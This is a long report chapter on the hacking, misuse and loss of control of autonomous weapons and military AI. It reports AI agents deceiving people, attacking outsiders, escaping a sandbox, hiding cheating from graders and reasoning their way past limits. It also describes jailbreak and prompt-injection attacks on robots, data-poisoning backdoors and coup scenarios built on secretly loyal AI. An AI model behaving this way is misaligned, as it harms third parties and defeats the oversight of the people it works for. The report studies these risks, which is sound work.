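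In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see their screens in real time and manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. The teams mostly used simple tools. Several weapons contained commercial software with the manufacturer's original password, which the testers looked up online, and one team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official told GAO that such times mean little because a determined enemy could spend months or years on the same task.

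The department distinguishes three kinds of attacker by their access. An insider is an authorised user with physical access. A "near-sider" can physically reach the system but has no authority to use it, like a visitor touring a warship. A remote attacker has neither physical access nor authority. One of the weapons kept out remote attackers but not insiders or near-siders. Several programme officials believed that their weapons were safer than ordinary computers because they had no direct internet connection, but GAO pointed out that attackers can also get in through radio and radar receivers.

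The operators often failed to notice the attacks. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it didn't try to hide. When testers rebooted one system, its operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed anyway. Another system's software detected the intruders, but its warning indicator was always red, so operators had learned to ignore it. This is a serious problem for supervised autonomous weapons, because an intruder who controls the terminal can influence what the supervisor sees.

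Programme offices already knew about some of the flaws. In one case they had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. But fixing a weapon's software is harder than fixing an office computer's. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days of release, although fully testing an update could take months.

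Some officials dismissed the results as unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have. The test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that this access stood in for the time and money of a capable enemy. The tests usually lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. In another test, the testers could not attack the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon used it. The testers' reply is convincing if the enemy is a rival state, which could steal design documents, but less so if it is a small armed group.

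For security reasons, GAO didn't name the systems it audited, and its category of major weapon programmes includes radios and satellites as well as missiles and aircraft. So the public can't tell how many of the systems could fire anything, or whether any of them selected its own targets. The programmes also had a chance to correct the flaws before the weapons reached troops.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) reported more testing during development, but also that three of the five programmes it examined had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Contractors have to deliver only what the contract specifies. The Army issued guidance on the problem in 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish theirs by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after GAO recommended it. The Navy guidance will also cover the Marine Corps.

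According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), fewer major programmes were completing key cybersecurity assessments on time than a year earlier. Four of 19 fast-track programmes had completed the assessments, or planned to, before moving to the next stage, compared with three of 12 the year before. The numbers are too small for the change to mean much, but both proportions are low. In its programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines, the Air Force plans to hold two key cybersecurity tests after production has started, when flaws are harder to correct. The department's testing office might not catch such delays. Its staff warned that the services could use fast-track routes to sidestep tests required by law, Defense News reported.

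These follow-ups count contracts and assessments, so they are a poor guide to whether two people could still take over a weapon in a day.

### Verified drone software

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funded the best-known attempt to keep such intruders out. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, engineers rebuilt the software of two aircraft using formal verification, the method of mathematical proof described earlier. One was a hobbyist's quadcopter and the other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself. A "red team" of professional security testers, with access to all the design documents and source code, attacked both aircraft before and after the rebuild.

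At first, the red team took over the quadcopter in several ways, some of them trivial. Boeing's engineers were confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. The red team broke into it within an hour, then reached the flight-control computer and took control of the entire system.

The engineers then divided the software on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground, into separate compartments. They ran these on seL4, a small operating-system core. Its developers had proved that programs running on it can exchange data only through connections that the designers allow. An attacker who breaks into the camera program should therefore stay confined to its compartment, whereas in ordinary software they may be able to reach the flight controls. The engineers also rewrote critical parts of the code, including about 80,000 of the quadcopter's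 100,000 lines, in a programming language that rules out many common memory errors.

The red team spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter and could not break into its systems. DARPA then gave the testers access to the camera compartment, but they could not reach the rest of the system from there. They also failed when the helicopter was flying with two pilots aboard. Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks during flight tests, both of which failed against the final version. In one, an infected device in a USB socket was meant to disable the camera. In the other, camera software that a supplier had supposedly tampered with was meant to change the helicopter's route.

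This is strong evidence because the testers attacked the same aircraft before and after the changes, and had far more information than most enemies would. But the people who built and funded the software also published the results. The testers found no flaw they could exploit in the rebuilt parts, but some of the older software remained, including the flight computer's commercial operating system, so the finding does not show that the helicopter is impossible to hack. Their final report described the aircraft as resilient against "most forms of attack".

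HACMS also did little about misuse by someone with valid credentials. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user could order anything, even a crash, because a military owner might have good reasons to destroy its own drone. They wrote that "no straightforward mitigation is possible" if an attacker steals such a user's identity. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that the programme did not consider how commands that seem harmless could cause a failure.

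The problem matters more when forces share their drones. The Little Bird used a NATO protocol that lets any compatible ground station control any compatible drone, with several levels of permission. One station might be allowed to point the camera, and another to change the route. The engineers verified that the helicopter would check these levels correctly, but they could not prove that the person at the ground station was entitled to the permission.

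### Robots that take orders in plain language

Some newer robots use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to turn a spoken or typed request into a series of movements. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a request phrased or framed so that the model complies anyway. Weapons raise a further problem, because a model that refuses requests based on their content doesn't necessarily check whether the speaker has any authority. It might therefore carry out an enemy's order if it is politely worded, or refuse a lawful order from its owner.

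*BadRobot* (2024) measured how often AI models that control robots accepted malicious instructions in digital tests. Plain malicious requests succeeded 25 per cent of the time on average. A set of 100 existing jailbreak prompts, of five types, succeeded only between 1 and 14 per cent of the time, because the models sometimes agreed to the request but stopped acting as robots and produced no usable action. Three attacks designed for robots succeeded 65, 66 and 83 per cent of the time.

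*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) describes attacks on three systems. The researchers could inspect the inner workings of the first, a self-driving model from Nvidia, and had partial knowledge of the second, a wheeled vehicle that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to plan its actions. With the third, a commercial robot dog called the Unitree Go2, they could only send requests and observe the responses. A separate language model wrote the requests and revised them until the robot complied. The attacks often reached a success rate of 100 per cent.

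According to *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of this research, such attacks need a lot of computing power and significant access to the target. The robot dog is a partial exception, because the researchers didn't need to know its internals, but they still had to send it repeated requests. A military drone that accepted commands only over an encrypted link would be much harder to reach. The survey also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material the model processes, such as a document or the text on a sign. This could matter more on a battlefield, because an enemy could place a sign in view of the drone's camera without having access to its command link.

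None of these robots was a weapon, and newer models may be harder to jailbreak. The success rates are for particular models and requests, so they can't be used as estimates for armed drones. They are still a good reason not to rely on a language model's training as the only barrier to an unauthorised attack.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model during training by slipping altered examples into the training data, which is called data poisoning. The aim may be to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. For example, a vehicle recogniser might label tanks correctly except when they carry a certain painted symbol, and then label them as buses. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because testers would have no reason to include the symbol.

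In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Training on far more clean data did not protect the larger models. Many people could publish 250 documents, whereas an attacker who had to alter, say, 1 per cent of a huge collection would need to control millions.

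That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish in response to the trigger phrase. The study is therefore evidence that poisoning can take little effort, but not that an outsider could train a weapon to attack its owner. The attacker would also have to get the poisoned examples into the weapon's training data. Armies that train models on photographs from the internet or reports from the public are more exposed than those that record all their own data, though an insider could poison the data in either case.

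### Comparing field cases with laboratory tests

Field cases tend to make intruders look more skilled than they are. Iran gained prestige by claiming to have outwitted the CIA, while the CIA had good reasons to say nothing, so the public heard mainly one side. When a drone disappears from radar, an army operating jammers has an incentive to claim credit, even if the drone broke down. Field cases can also make intrusion look rarer than it is, because an intruder who secretly reads a weapon's data for years may never appear in the record.

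Laboratory tests are more likely to exaggerate how easy an attack would be in war than to understate it. Their success rates apply only to attackers who have already reached the system, so estimating the risk in the field means multiplying the success rate by the chance of reaching the system unnoticed. If an attack works 83 per cent of the time but an enemy can reach only one robot in a hundred, it will take over fewer than one in a hundred. But if all the robots take orders from the same command software, an intruder who broke into it could reach them all at once. Failed laboratory attacks can overstate safety, because a future enemy may have more time than the six weeks spent attacking the Little Bird.

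Tests and field cases both suggest that intruders can divert a drone, but tests provide much stronger evidence that they can take full command of one. In the field cases described here, no intruder gave an armed drone a new target, except where soldiers repaired captured drones and piloted them themselves. The RQ-170 was unarmed, and the drones that headed for Belarus had lost their targets but had not been given new ones.

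### Insiders and soldiers who might refuse

Insiders can misuse weapons without breaking in. In the past, an officer who wanted to use an army without authority needed soldiers to carry out the orders, and some of them might refuse or warn others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that replacing soldiers with machines could remove this check.

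Even dictators depend on other people. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers remain loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. But designers could make an AI system that obeys one person. If such systems controlled enough weapons, that person could seize power without persuading anyone to help. The machines would not have to replace the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

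A plot that needs many soldiers can be harder to carry out, because any one of them may refuse and raise the alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plot needs 50 soldiers and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. If the same plot needs only three people and a fleet of drones, that chance rises to about 86 per cent. Real soldiers influence one another, so the protection is less reliable than this calculation suggests. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by creating the impression that success is inevitable, which would lead many soldiers to give way together.

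Forethought describes four ways in which someone could use military AI to stage a coup:

- A head of state could insist that the machines obey him as commander-in-chief, and the designers might fail to specify what happens when his orders conflict with the law.
- An executive at an AI company could build in a secret loyalty that passes the military's security tests.
- A group with much better hacking tools than everyone else could break into many systems at once, especially if they share the same software.
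- A company or official could use AI to build a new force in secret.

Unauthorised use is hardest to recognise when a head of state orders armed machines to surround the legislature. The order would come from the top of the chain of command with valid codes, so a machine that checked only the codes would detect no problem. The order would still be unauthorised, because the chain of command exists to pursue lawful objectives, and a soldier might recognise that this objective is unlawful.

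Forethought supports this argument with scenarios and did not test it on any military system. The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking. In April 2025, Forethought judged that existing AI was too limited to help significantly with a coup, and that attempts to train models to deceive their users were basic and easy to discover. AI has improved a lot since then, so those judgements may be out of date.

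Human soldiers have often been a poor safeguard against coups, and there is a strong argument that well-designed machines might be a better one. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all carried out by human forces. Designers could train machines to refuse unlawful orders, test them in thousands of scenarios and record every command. Forethought partly agrees, since it recommends training AI systems to follow the law and not to take part in coups. But this works only if the machine can distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves may disagree about which are lawful. Someone who controls software updates could also remove that training from every machine at once, which isn't possible with human soldiers.

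Drones still need people to load, fuel, repair and transport them, and those people could refuse too. This is a good safeguard for present fleets, but it would be weaker if robots did that work. It is also weaker against small attacks than against coups. An officer would need weeks of supplies to hold a capital, but might need only the drones already loaded to destroy a rival's headquarters.

A third reply is that governments can divide control so that nobody commands enough machines to seize power. Forethought recommends this, along with buying military AI from several suppliers and requiring several senior officials to approve certain orders. It accepts that a determined leader might remove these protections, but thinks they would still help, because other powerful people would have reason to defend them and many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity. This seems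 the most practical of the replies, because it doesn't depend on machines making good legal judgements.

A machine designed to refuse unlawful orders can also refuse its legitimate owner's lawful orders by mistake. Such a refusal would not be an unauthorised use of force, but it could lose a battle, and commanders who fear that will probably prefer machines that simply obey.

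## AI systems that exceeded their instructions

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's head of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that attacked its own side without being hacked or malfunctioning. In his account, which the Royal Aeronautical Society published, a simulated drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike and sometimes refused. The drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. After its trainers taught it that killing the operator would lose it points, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send the refusals.

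Newspapers around the world reported this as a real experiment. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he found its outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done, but it is useful for working out what would have to be true of a drone for this to happen.

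### Goals that omit limits

Suppose the imaginary drone finds ten missile sites and the operator would refuse four of the strikes. The drone scores six points if it obeys and ten if it first silences the operator. A five-point penalty for killing the operator reduces the score for that plan to five, which is worse than obeying. But silencing the operator by destroying the tower still scores ten, so the drone switches to that plan, which the trainers didn't think to penalise.

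The fault is in the score, which omits a limit that the owner took for granted. If the designers had awarded points only for strikes that the operator approved, the drone would have earned no points by silencing the operator. Even then, it could raise its score by hiding information that would have led the operator to refuse a strike.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One of their conditions is that the goals of each part of a system fit the higher-level goals it is meant to serve. An air force destroys missile sites to protect its own people, so a drone that kills its operator achieves the lower goal at the expense of the higher one. They add that people can lose control in this sense because of how an AI behaves, even if it is far below superintelligence (AI much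 more capable than any human).

Leaving a limit out of a system's instructions can be more dangerous when the system is more capable, because it considers more plans. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking an unstated limit and also scoring better than obeying would. A system that compares ten plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding such a plan, while one that compares 5,000 is almost certain to find one.

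### An attack during a British test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a security exercise with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to act on their own. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

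In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Much of this fits the idea of an omitted limit. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, but had not thought it necessary to tell them to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people. In a number of runs, a mistake in the set-up also led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules. But Mythos 5 sometimes went out of bounds even when it had the instructions it needed to finish properly.

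To test whether better information would have prevented the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI replayed the incident in simulation, starting just before the attack, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, although it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

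Stating the limit helped a great deal but was not enough. With only 25 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The instruction was in the summary, and the model might have given it more weight had it been in the original orders.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was part of the simulation, and gave bad arguments for this. For example, it found a settings file for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they lacked the training data to confirm it.

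In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. The figure was 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 7 or 8 per cent for two other models, and 1 per cent or less for the remaining four. The newer Anthropic models tried this much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. The researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or had become better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

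### The break-in at Hugging Face

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to its technical report, the agents got out through a flaw in a supporting service and searched for the answers to the test. They guessed that Hugging Face might have them, and between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of its working systems. They shared what they found on an improvised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the evaluation organisation's staff and an outside contractor, also concluded that the agents had coordinated the break-in over several days.

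In this case, OpenAI had built the limit into the environment, but the agents treated it as another obstacle. OpenAI attributes this partly to their training, in which developers reward models for successful answers. Some agents had earned rewards by copying hidden answers or gaining unauthorised access, and the training reinforced those habits. A model trained this way can repeat behaviour that earned rewards before, despite a clear order.

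Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Commanders can also give impossible orders without knowing it, for example by telling a group of drones to destroy a launcher that has already left the area.

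Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents had attacked it. It had already announced that an autonomous AI system was responsible but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A state attacked by another country's drones might similarly not know whose they were, or whether anyone had ordered the attack.

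Both incidents happened in tests with some normal safeguards switched off. OpenAI says that adding the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT service can make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. Supervision was also poor. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the run. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the "common failure" in these and similar incidents was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

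### How often models cheat

Most cheating by AI models is much less dramatic, such as looking up an answer they are supposed to work out. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, one of the five models tested.

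That rate is weak evidence of how often an armed system would attack a forbidden target, because the tasks and temptations are different. But models differ widely. In Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, two of the eight models never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while Mythos 5 tried in most runs. An armed force that builds a language model into its command software might therefore reduce the risk by choosing the right model, though it would have to check that the model had not behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

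### From software agents to weapons

Most weapons in service today could not do what Mythos 5 did. A Harpy may attack a friendly radar by mistake, but it has no representation of its operator and cannot work out that destroying a control tower would bring it more targets. A system can exceed its orders in pursuit of a goal only if it can predict the results of its actions and is able to take actions that its orders forbid.

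Colijn and Podar do not make this distinction. They argue that autonomous weapons can exploit loopholes in their goals, misapply those goals in new settings or resist being shut down, and conclude that people "can't reliably control" them. Their hypothetical scenarios require different levels of ability. In one, a system told to reduce the sound of gunfire starts attacking fireworks and building sites. Fairly simple software could do this with only a sound detector and a badly chosen measure of success. In another, a surveillance drone mistakes an aid convoy's movements for enemy activity, an error that a narrow system could also make.

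Other scenarios assume much more. In one, a system flags false targets during a war so that its owners won't shut it down for underperforming. It would have to understand that it has owners who are judging it, and what they might do. In another, a system gradually learns to prefer bridges and power plants as targets, which could not happen in flight if its developers froze the software before launch. The 2026 incidents make these scenarios more credible for systems built on advanced language models, but are weak evidence about a loitering munition. Colijn and Podar's conclusion is therefore too broad for the weapons armies now use, though it may fit some they are planning.

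Language models are more likely to affect the use of force through the command network than from inside a missile. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the US defence department was already using the company's Claude models for intelligence analysis and operational planning. A planning model could cause an unauthorised attack without controlling a weapon. If an officer asks for a way to keep a runway closed, the model could propose striking a repair depot and leave out of its summary that the depot is in a town. The officer could then approve the strike without knowing this. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tampered with their records to hide cheating from automated graders, though it saw little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. In the British test, Mythos 5 did try to deceive people.

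A language model can also reinterpret a limit, whereas a conventional program just compares a position with a boundary and stops when it reaches it. A model that behaves like Mythos 5 might conclude that a hospital on a no-strike list had closed, because this would allow it to strike a target next door. Engineers could prevent this by leaving the boundary check to a separate, simple program that the model can't change.

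Both incidents occurred with safeguards off, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so for military use. A military planning system has to help with some attacks and refuse others, so developers couldn't rely on the fairly simple rule available to a public chatbot, which can refuse to help with any attack. The system would have to judge what was authorised, and the experiments on Mythos 5 suggest that such judgements can fail during long, difficult tasks.

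### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US defence department insisted that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, whose models were already on the department's classified networks, refused to drop two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

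The department replied that it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, and that existing law and policy already governed both. It objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Officials also worried that, in an emergency, a supplier might withhold a tool that troops depended on.

At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

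The department has the better argument about command, because the legitimate owner would not fully control its own forces if a company could switch its software off during a battle. On reliability, Anthropic's argument is stronger, since a lawful use can still be beyond what a product can safely do. Five months later, the behaviour of one of Anthropic's own models in the British test gave that argument some support, although the task was a security exercise.

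Anthropic's refusal could limit only what its own models did. Within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks.

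## How a failure could spread through a fleet or start a war: models and wargames

A broken sensor, an intruder, or an AI model that reinterprets its orders can cause a wrong attack. The harm depends on how long the weapon continues, how many other weapons do the same thing, and how the other side responds. No fleet of autonomous weapons is publicly known to have failed in a crisis between armed states, so researchers rely on calculations, comparisons with other fast automated systems, and wargames, in which players act out a conflict under set rules.

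### The damage one weapon can do

Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before someone corrects it. This depends partly on the hazard of a single attack, which varies with the warhead and the kind of target. A 2,000-pound bomb is more hazardous than a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets tanks or radars. Damage potential also depends on how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long it takes someone to correct it.

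Improving one of these factors may not reduce the harm if another factor is limiting it. If a faulty drone carries four missiles and fires one a minute, and its crew needs ten minutes to stop it, it will fire all four. Cutting the crew's reaction time to five minutes would save nobody, because the drone would still run out of missiles first, but cutting it to two minutes would save about half the victims.

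Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, and could all use the same sensor and software, to show what autonomy adds. The HARM is an American missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes, and its seeker has a narrow view and little time to search. If the software mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the missile would hit a friendly radar only if one were in that view. The Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, and covers a much wider area, so with the same software fault it is far more likely to come across a friendly radar.

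Each HARM or Harpy can hit only one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack. When crews launch several, however, a mistake is more likely to be repeated with Harpies than with HARMs. If a crew fires a HARM every five minutes and the first one hits a friendly radar, they can learn of the mistake before firing the next. If they launch a Harpy every five minutes and the first one hits a friendly radar after an hour, another eleven are already in the air, and the crew may be unable to recall them.

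The other two weapons in the comparison are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One sends each radar's location to a person, who approves or refuses the shot. That person can consider things the sensor can't detect, such as whether the radar is next to a block of flats. If the first missile goes astray, the person can refuse the next. The other drone needs no approval, so it could attack friendly radars until it ran out of missiles. Scharre suggests this drone might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and roam for thousands of miles.

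A weapon can also cause trouble without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, with comparing a drone that ignores commands to a mad guard dog. Troops would have to avoid it as they would a minefield, but the area to avoid could be far larger.

### When every copy has the same fault

Scharre worries more about the damage that all weapons of one type could do together. If an army sends out 1,000 identical drones, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking friendly vehicles, the outcome depends on whether the faults are independent. They might be if the cause is a loose wire, which one drone can have without the others. About ten drones would then fail, and more than 20 would fail in fewer than one deployment in 500.

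A common fault is a defect present in every copy of a system. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 drones has such a defect, and there is a 1 per cent chance that conditions on the day trigger it. Then 99 deployments in 100 will pass without a failure, and in the other one all 1,000 drones will attack friendly vehicles. The average is ten failures per deployment (1,000 × 0.01), the same as if each drone had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing.

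An army can plan for ten failures by spreading out its vehicles and holding some in reserve, but it may not survive 1,000. The common fault is also harder to discover. With independent faults, the army would see about ten failures the first time it used the fleet and could start looking for the cause. With a common fault, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of using the fleet 50 times without seeing a single failure.

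Real fleets are probably somewhere between these extremes. A defect that appears only in fog will affect only the drones in fog. An army could also divide its fleet among four independently written programs, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in all 250 of its drones. The chance of losing the whole fleet would fall to one in 100 million, while the chance of losing at least a quarter of it would rise to about 4 per cent. The average would still be ten failures. But one in 100 million is too low, because separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson found.

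Scharre argues that people are less likely than machines to fail all at once, because they make different mistakes in the same situation. This is true of momentary misreadings, but less so of errors that come from training or doctrine. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, had all learned from the same army to trust the same system. Even so, thousands of soldiers would be very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same minute, whereas copies of a program could easily do so.

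### Fighting that nobody ordered

A shared fault or a single false detection could also start fighting that the weapons' owner had not chosen. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because the crew can't get it back. A reusable drone can return, so a commander can send it on patrol before anyone has fired. Scharre points out that a commander who sends out an armed, autonomous drone this way may have delegated the decision to start hostilities.

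Armies could have sensible reasons for such patrols. An autonomous aircraft can react quickly, resist jamming and enter a dangerous area without risking a pilot. These advantages are greatest during a crisis, when a mistaken shot would also be most dangerous.

For example, two states might have armed drones watching each other over a disputed strait, both with orders to fire only if attacked. Sunlight glints off one drone's wing, and the other drone's software classifies the flash as a missile launch and fires. The first drone detects the real missile and fires back, and other drones nearby join in. Both states lose aircraft before an officer on either side looks at a screen.

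Only the first machine made an error, by firing without authorisation. Its owner had permitted it to fire only in reply to an attack, and there had been no attack. The second machine followed its owner's orders when it fired back, though the law of self-defence might treat that shot differently. Both governments could truthfully deny having ordered the fighting.

Even a small error rate can make such an incident likely if drones meet foreign craft often enough. Suppose 100 drones each meet two foreign craft a day for 90 days, for a total of 18,000 encounters. If the chance of mistaking an encounter for an attack is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9999^18,000, or about 83 per cent. The average number of mistakes is 1.8.

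All these inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the error rate. If that rate is 1 in a million, the chance of at least one mistake falls to about 1.8 per cent. Nobody has published an error rate for encounters of this kind.

The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent and equally risky. If a common fault made all 100 drones misread the same conditions at the same moment, there would be only 180 separate chances for an error, two a day for 90 days. The chance of any mistake would fall to about 1.8 per cent, but a mistake would involve 100 shots instead of one, which would look to the other side like a planned attack.

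Finally, a wrong shot does not necessarily lead to war. If one mistake in 20 led to serious fighting, the chance of serious fighting over the 90 days would be about 9 per cent. The actual share of mistakes that lead to fighting depends on how governments react, which is the subject of the wargames.

### Opposing swarms and the flash crash

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) argues that the danger grows when both sides have such weapons. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, facing each other at close range during a crisis. Each side's software would have a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack. A drone that waited for confirmation might not survive to fire, so designers would have a strong reason to let it fire without waiting. A glint of sunlight, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction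 could then set off an exchange of fire.

Two programs that are each safe in their owner's tests can still behave badly together, and neither side could test for this properly in advance. An army can fly its own drones against each other, but its enemy won't share the software those drones would face.

A harmless example occurred on Amazon in April 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs pushed the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. If one program always charges 1 per cent less than its competitor and the other always charges 25 per cent more, the price rises by about 24 per cent a round, and a $50 book passes $23 million after about 61 rounds. Each rule makes some sense by itself. Two military programs would escalate in the same way if each responded with slightly more force than it estimated the other side had used.

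The better-known example is the "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010. Share indices and the share prices of important companies collapsed, and fast computerised trading played an essential part. "Circuit breakers", rules that suspend trading when prices move too sharply, stopped the fall from spreading. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, people who fear a military equivalent call it a "flash war".

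The most serious flaw in the comparison is that states in a crisis have no authority above them that can stop the process. As Altmann and Sauer point out, a stock exchange does have one, which can enforce the same rules on every trader. If one government switches its drones off and the other doesn't, the first may lose its drones. An exchange can also cancel trades afterwards, which has no equivalent once a ship has been sunk. Small market crashes happen daily, so regulators get regular practice, whereas governments might have to handle their first clash of swarms with no practice at all.

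In other ways, the comparison exaggerates the danger. A trading program can place another order almost at once, but a drone has to fly to its target and soon runs out of missiles. The first exchange over the strait might last seconds, but the fighting would take hours to spread to other seas and would probably need orders from people. A flash war is therefore easier to imagine as a sudden local battle than as a whole war fought before people can react, and the larger danger is probably how governments respond to that battle.

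Altmann and Sauer also think swarms could frighten governments without malfunctioning. If cheap drones could attack nuclear launchers, antennas or submarines, a nuclear-armed state might fear losing its weapons to a surprise attack, even if its enemy had no such plan. It might then mistake a stray drone for the start of an attack. They accept that this argument applies mainly where both sides have swarms. Their case rests on reasoning and comparisons rather than experiments. Altmann and Sauer belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favour a ban on autonomous weapons.

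### What human delay is worth

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought the United States would start a nuclear war with far more than five missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. The system had misclassified sunlight reflected off clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

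Petrov had no better sensors than the computer, but he knew something about why a country might attack, and he had a little time. Altmann and Sauer note that ballistic missiles took between 10 and 30 minutes to arrive, and bombers several hours, so Cold War officers could double-check an alarm. A missile fired by a drone three kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second, arrives in ten seconds. An officer could hardly read the warning in that time, let alone check it with another station.

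The Petrov case is weaker evidence of whether people are generally reliable. Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch, so Petrov was not the only barrier to nuclear war. The record of false alarms is also a biased sample, because if one had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to count them.

Delay helps only if better information arrives during it, or if the person waiting knows something the machine doesn't. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had little new information and little knowledge that the machine lacked, so their minute was of little use. For a drone over the strait, a ten-minute delay would be useful if another aircraft could look at the supposed attacker, but it would add little if the officer only looked longer at the same false symbol.

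### Wargames with human players

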